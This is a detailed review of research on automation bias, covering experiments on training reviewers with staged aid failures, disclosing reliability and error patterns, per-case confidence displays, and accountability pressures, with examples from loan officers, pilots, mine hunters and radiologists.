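The students practised with an aid that was always right, and were told it would be highly reliable but not perfect. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis in the working session was false. The aid then diagnosed either five or 20 faults correctly before giving a false diagnosis at the end. All the students expected to work for two and a half hours, so those in the shorter sessions could not tell that the end was near.

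| Correct diagnoses before the final false one | No earlier failure: followed it | One earlier failure: followed it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

Reichenbach and colleagues report a significant difference in the totals (p < 0.03). An exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives a p-value of about 0.05. The result supports the idea that exposing people to false diagnoses helps protect against them later, but a few more errors in the exposed group would have overturned it.

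Trust ratings fell sharply after the early failure and slowly recovered as the aid kept getting things right, but checking stayed high. Over the longer sessions, students who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the readings needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others, and did not take significantly longer to decide. An employer who measured only trust might wrongly conclude that the early failure no longer affected how people worked.

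However, almost all of the benefit came from the short sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, the students who had seen a failure made only one fewer error than those who had not, although it was in these sessions that they opened more readings. The protection may have faded, or the pattern may be chance, since each group had only 22 people and the researchers found no significant effect of the number of correct diagnoses. A two-hour session also cannot show how long the benefit lasts over weeks and months.

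### Looking without seeing

In another experiment in the 2012 paper, 42 students worked with the aid and 14 diagnosed every fault by hand. Those with the aid had all heard the warning but had never seen the aid fail. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one.

Of the 42 students, 18 followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. The fault was not hard to identify, since 13 of the 14 students working by hand got it right. Of the 18 who followed the aid, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, so they had apparently checked the diagnosis and accepted it anyway.

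The log files show that students who caught the error spent much longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults. Students who followed the aid moved through the readings at their usual pace. This suggests that they didn't notice the contradiction, since noticing it and then deciding to believe the aid would probably have slowed them down too.

Manzey and colleagues added a memory test to the experiment with 88 students. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis. The student then answered questions about what the aid had proposed, which readings the student had opened and how those readings compared.

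Of the 11 students who followed the false diagnosis, six had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the meter had shown a much lower one. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could not clearly explain why he had followed it. Among the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, four failed to recall all the necessary readings.

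Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". They compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. On this account, the students kept checking after they had stopped thinking about the results.

The memory test cannot show whether students who accepted the diagnosis never took in the nitrogen flow reading, or read it correctly and then misremembered it, as the pilots with phantom memory did. Students who had just rejected the diagnosis because the flow was low had good reason to remember the reading. The timing data make the first explanation more likely, but they come from a different group of students, and nobody recorded what anyone was thinking while the reading was on the screen.

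Whichever explanation is right, a course that persuades people to check more can prevent only some of the errors. In the two experiments of the 2012 paper, 29 students followed a false diagnosis, and 16 of them had opened every necessary reading. A rule that made everyone open every necessary reading could therefore have prevented at most 13 of the 29 errors. Such a rule could have prevented a larger share in the experiment on missed alarms, where about four in five of the students who followed the false diagnosis had left some of the evidence unopened.

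Logs that show whether a reviewer opened a document would not reveal this problem. A benefits officer could open every payslip and still miss an income that differs from the figure the software used. Training might have to require trainees to assess what a document shows as well as open it. For example, a trainee could write down what the payslip should show if the software were right, then what it does show. The Berlin researchers did not test such an exercise, so its effect is unknown.

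### What ordinary practice teaches

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that simple practice does not overcome complacency. Experiments have tried up to 60 minutes of practice without success. This is expected if people adjust their checking to what they experience, because trainees who practise with a working aid learn that it works. The warned students in the experiment on missed alarms practised for an hour with a faultless aid, and four-fifths of them then overlooked the first fault the aid missed.

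Practice at the underlying job may be more useful than practice with the aid. Among students in the Berlin experiments who had not met a false diagnosis before, the share who followed one was about 74% in the experiment on missed alarms, 43% in the first experiment of the 2012 paper and 20% in the experiment with 88 students. Those differences are larger than the 16-percentage-point improvement from seeing an early failure.

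The 88 students had an extra day of preparation, and the researchers admitted only people who passed a 45-minute practical test of diagnosing faults by hand. The students may therefore have performed better partly because they were more skilled at reading the raw evidence. But the experiments also used different versions of the simulation and the aid, so comparing them can suggest this explanation but not establish it. To test the explanation, researchers would need to randomly assign people to different amounts of manual practice and then give them all the same false diagnosis.

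### Student volunteers and frequent failures

The Berlin results come from one laboratory and one family of simulations. The participants were paid engineering students, mostly men in their twenties. Manzey and colleagues argue that these students resemble the people who later operate industrial plants. They also acknowledge that what develops within a few hours in a laboratory would take months or years at work.

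The aid also failed far more often than most organisations would tolerate. In the experiment on missed alarms, it failed on two of ten faults in the exposed group's training and on three of 14 in the test. By Moray's reasoning, it makes sense to check an aid nearly every time if it fails on one fault in five. The exposed students may have correctly learned that this aid was unreliable. If so, the results do not show that they had become more vigilant in general, or that they would keep checking an aid that failed once in 1,000 cases.

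Staged failures can also mislead trainees about how often the system fails. A trainee who has seen two failures in ten cases could expect the system to be wrong a fifth of the time at work, and start overturning sound decisions. The Berlin papers do not report how often students exposed to failures rejected correct diagnoses. A trainer could explain that the system fails much more often in the course than on the job, but none of these experiments tested whether that explanation would weaken the lesson.

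A realistic test would be slow. If a system errs once in 1,000 cases and a reviewer handles 50 a day, the reviewer will see about one error a month. Researchers would have to follow many reviewers for months to learn whether training had helped, or plant errors, as airport security services do when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

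## Does it help to tell reviewers how reliable the system is and why it errs?

Staged failures can give trainees a wrong idea of how often a system fails in real use, and an obvious remedy is to tell them the true rate. Reliability information can take several forms. A bank could tell its loan officers the scoring software's overall accuracy (say, 90%), the direction of its errors (it rejects good applicants more often than it approves bad ones), or the conditions in which errors cluster (such as applications from people with irregular incomes). The software could also show a confidence level with each score.

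Officers can decide which files need a closer look by checking the system's confidence in each one and whether the file meets conditions under which the system tends to err. The accuracy figure doesn't help them choose because it is the same for every application.

### What a reviewer can do with an accuracy figure

Suppose the software approves or refuses 1,000 applicants and gets 100 wrong. An officer who knows that it is 90% accurate, but cannot tell good applicants from bad ones, does best to agree every time, which leaves 100 errors. An officer who reasons that one decision in ten must be wrong, and so overturns one in ten at random, corrects about 10 errors and creates about 90 new ones, which leaves about 180. In general, someone who overturns a share q of the decisions at random is right in 0.9 − 0.8q of cases, which is highest when q is zero.

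This can still be true when the officer has some skill. An officer might judge 80% of applicants correctly without help and make mistakes that are unrelated to the software's. The two would then disagree on about 260 of the 1,000 applicants, and the software would be right about 180 of them and the officer about 80. If the officer can't tell these two groups apart, agreeing with the software is still the best policy.

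The accuracy figure becomes useful when the officer is surer of some files than of others. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the officer should overrule the software only when their own judgement is more than 90% likely to be right. That would take evidence such as a pay slip that plainly contradicts the software's income figure, rather than vague unease about the applicant. But the officer has to open the file to find the pay slip, and the accuracy figure gives them little reason to do so. If the officer is less accurate than the software, the figure gives them a reason to accept all its decisions.

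### Disclosed reliability in combat identification

An accuracy figure can still help people who have their own evidence to weigh against the system's. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands studied this with a simulated device for telling friends from enemies in combat (*Trust and reliance on an automated combat identification system*, 2009). A unit on the soldier's gun sends a laser signal, and a reply from a transponder on the target's helmet identifies a friend. If there is no reply, the target could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend without a working transponder.

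The researchers wanted to know whether people gave silence the right weight. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, a report for Canada's defence research agency, describes how they measured it. They recorded how often participants correctly engaged enemies and how often they wrongly engaged friends, calculated each participant's threshold for shooting, and compared it with the ideal one. If shooting a friend and sparing an enemy are equally bad, signal detection theory gives the ideal threshold for a silent target as

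c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d'

Here p is the chance that a silent target is an enemy, and d' is how well the soldier can tell enemies from friends by eye. In an invented example with a d' of 1, the ideal threshold is −0.69 if two-thirds of silent targets are enemies and −1.39 if four-fifths are. A lower threshold means being readier to shoot. Soldiers rely too much on the silence if their threshold is below the ideal, and too little if it is above.

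Participants had difficulty estimating the device's reliability. According to Bryant, telling them the true figure led them to trust and rely on the device appropriately. That fits the arithmetic above, since a soldier who can also see the target needs to know how much weight to give the silence. Knowing the figure helped participants set a better threshold, but that does not improve their ability to recognise a friend with a broken transponder. The threshold also combines decisions about friends and enemies, so it does not show how much of the benefit came from cases in which the silence was misleading.

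Knowing how reliable a device is may not be enough to change how much people rely on it. In the same experiment, beliefs about the device's reliability correlated with trust in it, and trust correlated with reliance, but beliefs were only weakly related to reliance.

Barg-Walkow and Rogers examined what happens when people are given the wrong reliability figure (*The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use of Automation*, 2016). Their participants did two tasks at once with an aid that was 75% reliable. The researchers told some participants that it was 90% reliable, some 75% and some 60%. Those who had heard too high a figure corrected their opinion after the first day. Those who had heard too low a figure kept underrating the aid for the rest of the experiment, which lasted two days in one version and four in the other. Yet the groups differed little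 in how they used the aid.

The two experiments seem to disagree about whether a stated reliability figure affects reliance, perhaps because participants in the later one worked with the aid for several days. They could learn from experience how reliable it was, which would have made the figure matter less. Either way, an employer should be wary of quoting the supplier's figure, because it comes from the supplier's test cases. A bank with many self-employed customers could see a quite different error rate.

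### False alarms and misses

Two systems with the same overall accuracy can call for opposite kinds of caution. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) used such a pair in an experiment on finding naval mines, reported in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*. Seventy people from a Canadian university, aged 20 on average, looked at sonar images of the seafloor and clicked on any mine they saw. In some blocks of trials, an aid drew a box around whatever it classed as a mine. Each participant viewed 100 images with the aid at each of two settings, and half of the images contained a mine.

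The table gives the aid's record at each setting, with the last two rows calculated from the counts above them.

| | Low false-alarm setting | High false-alarm setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mines boxed (of 50) | 39 | 45 |
| Empty images boxed (of 50) | 6 | 12 |
| Images handled correctly (of 100) | 83 | 83 |
| Chance that a box marks a real mine | 87% | 79% |
| Chance that an image without a box is empty | 80% | 88% |

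A student should look harder at images without a box when the aid is at the low setting, and be more suspicious of the boxes when it is at the high setting. Someone who knew only that the aid was 83% accurate could not have worked this out.

Knocton and colleagues showed every student examples of the aid's hits, misses and false alarms. They then told half the students, before each block, the false-alarm rate and whether it was high or low. The other students had to guess the rate, because nobody received feedback on their answers during the test.

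The informed students trusted the aid more than the uninformed students did, but they were no better at telling images with mines from images without. Uninformed students' threshold for reporting a mine fell from 1.12 at the low setting to 1.01 at the high one, so they became more willing to report mines when the aid did. Informed students' threshold fell only from 1.12 to 1.09.

It is hard to tell whether the steadier threshold was an improvement. Students who used the information well would have doubted the boxes more and the blank images less at the high setting, and these adjustments could cancel out in an overall threshold. Students who ignored the aid's setting would also have had a steady threshold. These two kinds of student would have responded differently to the false boxes and to the mines without a box, but Knocton and colleagues combined correct and incorrect cues in their analysis.

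The briefing also overstated how often the aid would give false alarms. The script put them at 24% or 12% of trials, but those were the rates among empty images, and the true shares of all trials were 12% and 6%. As printed, the script also appears to describe the aid as finding fewer mines at the high setting, when it found more. Students who took the briefing literally would have expected the aid to give many false alarms and find few mines.

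The aid did not improve the students' accuracy. They were right on 84% of images in their second block without it, and on 81% and 82% with it. The aid alone was right on 83%, so students who always agreed with it would have done about as well.

Mines are far rarer on real seabeds than in the experiment's images. If one image in 100 contained a mine and the aid kept the same hit and false-alarm rates, only about 6% of its boxes would mark a real mine at the low setting and under 4% at the high one. Nearly every image without a box would contain no mine. An instructor who tells reviewers which way a system tends to err therefore has to use rates from the kind of cases they will see.

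People learn something about which kind of error a system tends to make even without a briefing. Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, had people drive a simulated farm vehicle with an imperfect collision alarm. They developed different habits depending on whether the alarm tended to miss obstacles or to sound for no reason. But they also rated the alarm as less reliable when its errors were recent, so an accurate briefing could correct impressions that give recent errors too much weight.

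Reviewers who know about a system's bias can also use it as a shortcut. *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* describes an experiment in which 28 soldiers looked for simulated people with a detector that found one type of target more readily than another. If a detector highlights enemies more often than civilians, a highlight is evidence that someone is an enemy. Justin Hollands, who had worked on the combat identification experiments, says in Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* that participants who knew about the detector's bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it.

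Whether that is desirable depends on how strong the evidence is. Suppose a detector highlights 90 of 100 enemies and 50 of 100 civilians, so a highlighted figure is an enemy 64% of the time. Soldiers who treated every highlight as proof would correctly identify 90 enemies but mistake 50 civilians for enemies, and telling them about the bias would make those mistakes more likely.

### Explaining why the system errs

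Telling reviewers why a system errs can make them too forgiving of it, even though an explanation seems to give them more to reason with than a number does. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003) reports this finding from three studies at Cameron University in Oklahoma. Students used an automated aid to help them decide whether each slide of the terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base, contained a camouflaged soldier.

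The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable. Those who had learned why it might err kept more of their trust and relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted.

The explanation, then, prevented under-reliance when the aid was good but encouraged overreliance when it was poor. A likely reason is that an explained error looks like an exception. A student who knows why the aid got one slide wrong may consider the matter settled and fail to notice how often the aid makes mistakes.

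In exposure training, a trainer who worries that staged failures will make reviewers too suspicious could explain each failure as it happens. The explanation might keep reviewers from rejecting correct outputs later, or it might undo the caution that the failures were meant to teach. Dzindolet's students saw errors and explanations together, but they were not practising to become better checkers, so the experiment doesn't show which effect explanations would have in training.

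Explanations also differ in how much they help with the next case, and the more helpful ones describe where the system fails. "The software learned from old data" excuses an error without helping anyone find another. In the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, the statement that the dashboard did not recognise the title "Magister" would have led participants to the applicant it had underrated.

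### Teaching people where a model fails

Suppose the loan software's 100 errors are unevenly spread. It gets 16 of 800 applications wrong for people with regular salaries, and 84 of 200 wrong for people with irregular incomes. Its overall accuracy is still 90%. An officer with time to check 200 files would come across about 20 of the errors in a random sample, but 84 by choosing the applicants with irregular incomes.

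The officer still needs to be able to judge those files. The software is right about 116 of the 200, so an officer who overturned all 200 decisions would make 116 new errors, for a total of 132 with the 16 among salaried applicants. An officer who decided all 200 without the software and got four in five right would make 40 errors, or 56 with the same 16 added. Knowing where errors cluster helps reviewers catch more of them without adding too many new ones only if they can do the underlying job.

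Researchers have begun to teach new users when an AI model is reliable and when it errs as part of their introduction to it, which the researchers call onboarding. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022) had crowd workers answer questions that required combining several pieces of text, with an AI model's help. In the teaching stage, workers solved selected examples and learned which similar cases each example's lesson applied to. An algorithm picks examples that together cover the model's strengths and weaknesses, on the assumption that people facing a new case recall the most similar example and rely on the model if it did well there.

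Workers who drew the right lessons from the examples performed better afterwards. But people who grasp a model's weaknesses from a few examples may already have been better at answering the questions, so this comparison probably overstates the effect of the teaching.

Mozannar and a larger group then tried stating the lessons in words, in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023). Their method searches for groups of similar cases in which people's usual reliance on the model is mistaken. A language model writes a short description of each group, and people learn the descriptions before they start. The onboarding improved accuracy when people looked for objects in images, but it was less effective when they answered questions. This may be because a visual condition such as poor light is easier to recognise in a new case than a type of question, but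 the experiment did not test this.

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) comes closest to separating the effects on how people handle right and wrong advice. Across its studies, 225 participants looked for fake reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. The researchers told some of them how the AI performed on particular groups of cases. These descriptions could improve accuracy both by helping people notice more of the AI's failures and by leading them to rely on it more where it was more accurate. A general warning gives people no basis for relying on the AI more in those cases.

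Showing people the circumstances of a case can serve the same purpose when nobody has worked out in advance where the system fails. *Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation* tested a tool for reassigning military surveillance resources at short notice. The tool showed operators the mission factors around a recommendation so that they could judge whether the data behind it suited the situation. As the title states, this reduced the damage done by imperfect automation. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, studied both whether people detect failures and where they look. Research of this kind needs both measures, because the Berlin experiments showed that where people look is not a reliable substitute for whether they detect failures.

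An organisation can teach reviewers where a system tends to fail only if someone has found those areas first. That requires a large set of cases with known correct answers, and many organisations that buy a system do not have such a set. The training also makes reviewers less likely to catch errors elsewhere. A loan officer who has learned to concentrate on irregular incomes has good reason to skim the salaried applicants' files, even though 16 of those applicants received the wrong decision. If a software update moved the errors to a new group of customers, the training would direct attention to the wrong files until someone revised it.

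### Confidence shown case by case

A system that reports its confidence in each output does some of this sorting automatically. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested the idea on 30 instructor pilots in a cockpit simulator that moved as an aircraft would. Each pilot flew 28 approaches with an aid that helped detect and handle icing. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can call for opposite responses, so a pilot who follows a wrong diagnosis may make the problem worse.

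Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw continually updated information about its confidence. Pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response was not working. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, even though the other group had been told its reliability.

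The reversals are the most relevant result for automation bias, because a pilot who reverses a failed response has noticed that something is wrong, while one who persists may still trust the first diagnosis. But neither stalls nor reversals measure how often pilots detected wrong advice, since a pilot can stall after correct advice or reverse a response that was the pilot's own idea. McGuirl and Sarter also had no group without reliability information, so their comparison shows that changing confidence values were better than a fixed figure, but not whether the fixed figure was better than nothing.

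The Canadian combat identification project supports the same conclusion. Bryant reports that in its third experiment, the researchers showed participants how reliable the device's feedback was, in one version through a graphic that degraded and dimmed as reliability fell. With that graphic, participants became better at distinguishing enemies from friends, whereas telling the mine hunters their aid's false-alarm rate had not improved their sensitivity. Showing the reliability information together with the identification, instead of separately, also brought participants' reliance on the device closer to the ideal.

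In both experiments, reviewers received the information at the moment of decision, which a training course alone cannot provide. A course can teach reviewers what the confidence values mean and what to do at each level, such as opening the source documents whenever confidence falls below a certain point. The usefulness of such a rule depends on how informative the values are. If a system shows 90% for every file, reviewers learn nothing beyond its overall accuracy, even if that number is exactly right.

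Confidence scores that vary from case to case can also mislead reviewers. If the loan software showed 98% confidence in the files of people with irregular incomes, officers following the rule would miss 84 errors in files they never opened, and might still feel they had been careful. Before training begins, an employer can check for this by grouping past cases according to the confidence the system showed and counting the errors in each group.

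## Do reviewers check more when they must answer for the result?

A loan officer can use a low confidence score to decide which file to open, but still has to read the file properly. One way to encourage careful reading is to make the officer answer for the decision. In the experiments on this idea, accountability means that people expect to justify their conduct to someone. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, distinguishes it from responsibility, which is an obligation. For example, a benefits officer is responsible for checking the software if that is part of her job, and accountable if she expects someone to ask how she checked it.

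Accountability might counteract one suspected cause of automation bias, which is that people feel less responsible for decisions when they use an aid. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warns that decision aids can weaken their users' sense of responsibility. In Skitka's first experiment, students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility made more errors.

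### Answering for the method or for the outcome

In the early 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked people to judge a defendant's guilt from several pieces of evidence. They tended to give too much weight to whatever they read first, but not if they knew beforehand that they would have to justify their verdict. Learning this after reading the evidence made no difference. This matters for automation because the system's recommendation is often the first thing a reviewer sees.

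In another of Tetlock's experiments, people who knew the views of the person they would answer to moved towards those views, while people who did not know them thought about the issue in more complex ways. Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock concluded in a 1999 review that accountability usually helps most when people learn of it before they decide and do not know what their audience thinks. The second condition is not met when reviewers know that their manager favours the software.

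What people have to answer for also matters. Under process accountability, a loan officer has to explain how she decided, for instance which documents she compared with the software's figures. Under outcome accountability, she has to answer for how the decision turned out, such as whether the borrower repaid. Because she only partly controls the outcome, an officer judged on it may focus on defending her decision instead of examining it. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found in 1992 that people were less inclined to keep putting money into a failing product if they expected to be judged on how they decided. In later research with employees and in a laboratory experiment with 211 people, process accountability made people explore more and outcome accountability made them explore less.

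A ten-month forecasting tournament gave a different result. It randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to process accountability, outcome accountability, both or neither. Those who answered for outcomes made more accurate forecasts than those who answered for their process, and the gap grew over time. Process accountability did more than outcome accountability to make forecasters share what they knew.

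Outcome accountability worked better in the tournament because forecasters could learn from their results, but many reviewers cannot learn from theirs. A refused applicant never gets the chance to repay, so the bank's records don't show that a refusal was wrong, while a wrong approval shows up as a default. An officer who answers only for those records has a good reason to go along with every "high-risk" label. And if the software errs once in 1,000 cases, an officer who accepts every answer without opening a file will still be right 99.9% of the time.

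### Students who answered for accuracy, speed or tracking

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick tested accountability on the simulated flying task in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). The 181 participants, none of them pilots, were split into five groups. Four groups were each accountable for one thing: overall performance, accuracy, response speed, or how well they kept the joystick on target. The fifth was not accountable for anything.

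Participants who were accountable for overall performance or accuracy checked the aid more and made fewer omission and commission errors. Those who were accountable for speed or tracking did no better than those who were not accountable. If the groups were of equal size, each had about 36 people, so a comparison between two groups could reliably detect only differences of about two-thirds of a standard deviation or larger. Accountability for speed or tracking might have had a smaller effect, good or bad, that went undetected.

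Accountability seems to have directed effort to whatever people had to answer for, rather than making them more careful in general. Everyone in the four accountable groups expected to be judged, but only two of the groups checked more. A manager who asks reviewers each week how many files they closed is making them answerable for speed, and on this evidence should not expect them to check more.

It is less clear that having to justify themselves made the two successful groups check. Telling people they will answer for accuracy also tells them that accuracy is the goal. Without that instruction, a student could reasonably have concentrated on the joystick, which needed constant attention, and treated the gauges as secondary. The two groups might have improved just as much if the researchers had asked for accuracy and promised not to look at anyone's results.

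Skitka's report to NASA contains some evidence against this objection. In the experiment on warnings, she emphasised to every crew that their job was to perform correctly and accurately, but did not make anyone answerable for it. The crews still made many commission errors, following an average of 3.25 of the six wrong directives. Because every crew was given the goal of accuracy, the experiment can't show whether it prevented some errors. A direct test would need four groups: one with only the accuracy goal, one with only an interview to follow, one with both and one with neither.

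The experiment also doesn't show whether holding people accountable for their process works differently from holding them accountable for the outcome. All four accountable groups answered for some aspect of their performance, but none answered specifically for how they used the aid. In this simulation, the difference hardly matters to someone who wants to be accurate, because checking the gauges and the map always gives the right answer. A loan officer, however, can read a file carefully and still be wrong about the borrower.

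### The same pressure on airline pilots

Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues had already tested accountability on professionals in a study published in 1998. About 25 airline pilots, all used to highly automated cockpits, flew a simulator in which the automation sometimes failed without alerting them and once gave a false warning. Making some of the pilots accountable had no significant effect on performance.

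The pilots' omission errors reached 55%, and every pilot shut down an engine in response to a false fire warning. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that "virtually all" of them did so. It describes displays that closely resembled those of a Boeing 747-400 and a false warning from the system that alerts crews to engine trouble. While preparing for the flight, the pilots had been reminded that there were five other signs of an engine fire. Afterwards, they wrote in a questionnaire that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

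These pilots knew the right procedure and could state it, but they did something else. Aviation Today suggests that self-doubt may have been the reason in some cases. A pilot who has not been following events closely may assume that he has missed something before he suspects the computer. If that is right, the prospect of an interview could make him more likely to act on the computer's message, since that may be the easiest choice to defend when he doubts his own grasp of the situation.

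The study is too small to show that accountability has no effect on professionals. With 12 or 13 pilots in each group, a difference would have to exceed one standard deviation to have an 80% chance of reaching significance. The pilots in the comparison group may also have felt accountable without any instruction. Examiners regularly assess airline pilots, and these pilots were flying the simulator for NASA researchers, so a sentence in a briefing may have added little to their sense of accountability.

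### Why feeling accountable is different from being made accountable

When the researchers reanalyzed the data, they found that some pilots had reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they dealt with the automation. These pilots were significantly more likely than the others to double-check the automation against other instruments, and less likely to make errors.

Two conference abstracts from 1996 present accountability as a remedy for automation bias, based on a benefit among people who perceived themselves as accountable. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, call accountability a "debiasing" intervention. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, describe studies designed to test the effects of accountability pressures on students and commercial pilots. Neither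 abstract gives a result for the pressure that the researchers applied. The 1998 publication reports that this pressure had no significant effect among the pilots.

The correlation has at least two other explanations. Pilots who had checked a lot would have noticed this, and could truthfully say afterwards that they had felt accountable for how they used the automation. Or conscientious people may both check more and feel more accountable, regardless of where they work or what they are told.

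An invented example shows how large a gap the second explanation could produce. Suppose that 12 of 24 pilots are careful by habit and catch 75% of the automation's failures, while the other 12 catch 25%. Ten of the careful pilots say they feel accountable, and so do two of the others. The 12 pilots who feel accountable catch 67% of failures on average, and the 12 who don't catch 33%. But feeling accountable has no effect in this example, so if a chief pilot made all 24 feel accountable, the overall rate would stay at 50%.

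The false fire warning further limits what the correlation can show. If every pilot shut down the engine, even a strong sense of accountability did not prevent that error, and the advantage of the pilots who felt accountable must have come from the other events.

To show that accountability can be instilled, researchers would have to assign it at random, confirm before any error occurred that it changed how accountable people felt, and find that those assigned to it checked more and made fewer mistakes. The student experiment meets the first and last conditions, and it remains the best evidence that imposed accountability can work.

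### Combat identification and a game with an AI partner

In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) gave 52 undergraduates a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students the researchers had made accountable. Shah and Bliss suggest that accountability may reduce the harm done by unreliable automation.

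A difference between two groups can disappear because the worse group improves or because the better one declines. Suppose that students who are not accountable always agree with the aid, so they get 40 of 100 targets wrong with the poorer aid and 20 wrong with the better one. If accountability led all students to ignore the aid and judge for themselves, and they were right 75% of the time, both groups would make 25 errors. The difference would be gone, but students with the better aid would make five more errors than before. To know whether accountability helped people tell good advice from bad, we need to know how often they agreed with the aid when it was right and how often they agreed when it was wrong.

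The experiment was also small. If Shah and Bliss divided the students evenly among the four combinations, each group had 13, few enough that a real difference between two groups could easily fail to reach statistical significance. An aid that is right 60% of the time is little better than a coin toss when the choice is between friend and enemy. Accountable students may have discovered that this aid was hardly worth consulting, but few people who review a commercial product's decisions will find the same.

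Wilkins tested whether accountability works when no authority figure is in the room, since in earlier experiments the researcher had been present and had posed as one. Forty people played a computer simulation in which they could share resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed significantly in how many resources they shared and in the player's and the partner's scores, but not in the combined score or in any of six workload ratings. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021) appears to report the same experiment, and as its title indicates, the accountable players shared more.

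To measure accountability, Wilkins also asked players how prepared they were to justify their decisions to an interviewer. The answers did not differ significantly between the groups. The pilots showed the reverse pattern, in which feeling accountable was associated with better performance but the instruction had no detectable effect. The wording of Wilkins's question may partly explain the lack of difference, because someone can be acutely aware of a coming interview and still feel badly prepared for it.

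The experiment has limited relevance to reviewers of automated decisions. Sharing more with a partner is a change in behaviour, but it is different from catching the partner's mistakes. The comparison group also thought that nobody would ever see what they did, so some of the effect may have come simply from being observed. Most reviewers are already observed. A benefits officer, for example, knows that the office computer records her decisions.

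### Telling reviewers that they own the decision

An employer who tells reviewers "you own this decision" makes them responsible for it, but they are accountable only if they expect someone to ask about it. They also need to know what that person will ask. Even this may not make them check more. Kupfer and colleagues told some participants to expect questions about their choice of applicants, and those participants checked no more than the control group.

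Having to answer for the result can also push reviewers towards following the software. Suppose an officer expects three times as much blame for a wrong decision if she went against the software's advice than if she followed it. To minimise her expected blame, she should overrule the software only when she is more than 75% sure it is wrong. If the blame were equal, the threshold would be 50%. So if she is 60% sure the software is wrong, she follows it even though she thinks it has probably made a mistake.

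Many organisations could create this imbalance unintentionally by requiring a written reason only when a reviewer overrules the system, so that agreeing takes less effort and avoids embarrassment. Asking for reasons in a random sample of all decisions would remove the difference and also cover cases where the reviewer wrongly agreed. Tetlock's results suggest telling reviewers about this before they start work, and having the questions asked by someone not known to favour the software.

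The questions would also have to ask what the evidence shows. "Did you open the payslip?" only encourages reviewers to open it, and many of the Berlin students who followed a false diagnosis had opened every reading they needed. "What income does the payslip show, and how does it compare with the software's figure?" is harder to answer without having looked properly. It is a reasonable guess that the second kind of question works better, but the experiments described here did not compare the two.

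Whether it is fair to blame reviewers is a separate question from whether blame makes them check more. Jovchevski and colleagues think a person can plausibly be called negligent for following a system without consulting readily accessible evidence against it. But an employer who makes reviewers responsible for every decision may blame them for errors they could not have prevented.

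## What has been found among trained and experienced professionals?

An employer who doubts that warnings or accountability will work could give the review to an experienced professional. Most of the experiments described so far tested students who had learned their task within hours or days. Years of practice should teach a reviewer more about where errors tend to occur and what they look like, but the airline pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire warning suggest that experience is not always enough.

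### Radiologists and pathologists

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

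| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the automated suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists rated more than twice as many mammograms correctly as the least experienced, but they still got over half wrong.

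The two columns describe different mammograms, and the radiologists did not rate any of them without a suggestion. If the most experienced would have rated 80% of the second group correctly on their own, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 35 percentage points. If those mammograms were harder and they would have rated only 60% correctly, the drop was about 15 points. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) adds that the AI was simulated and erred far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers.

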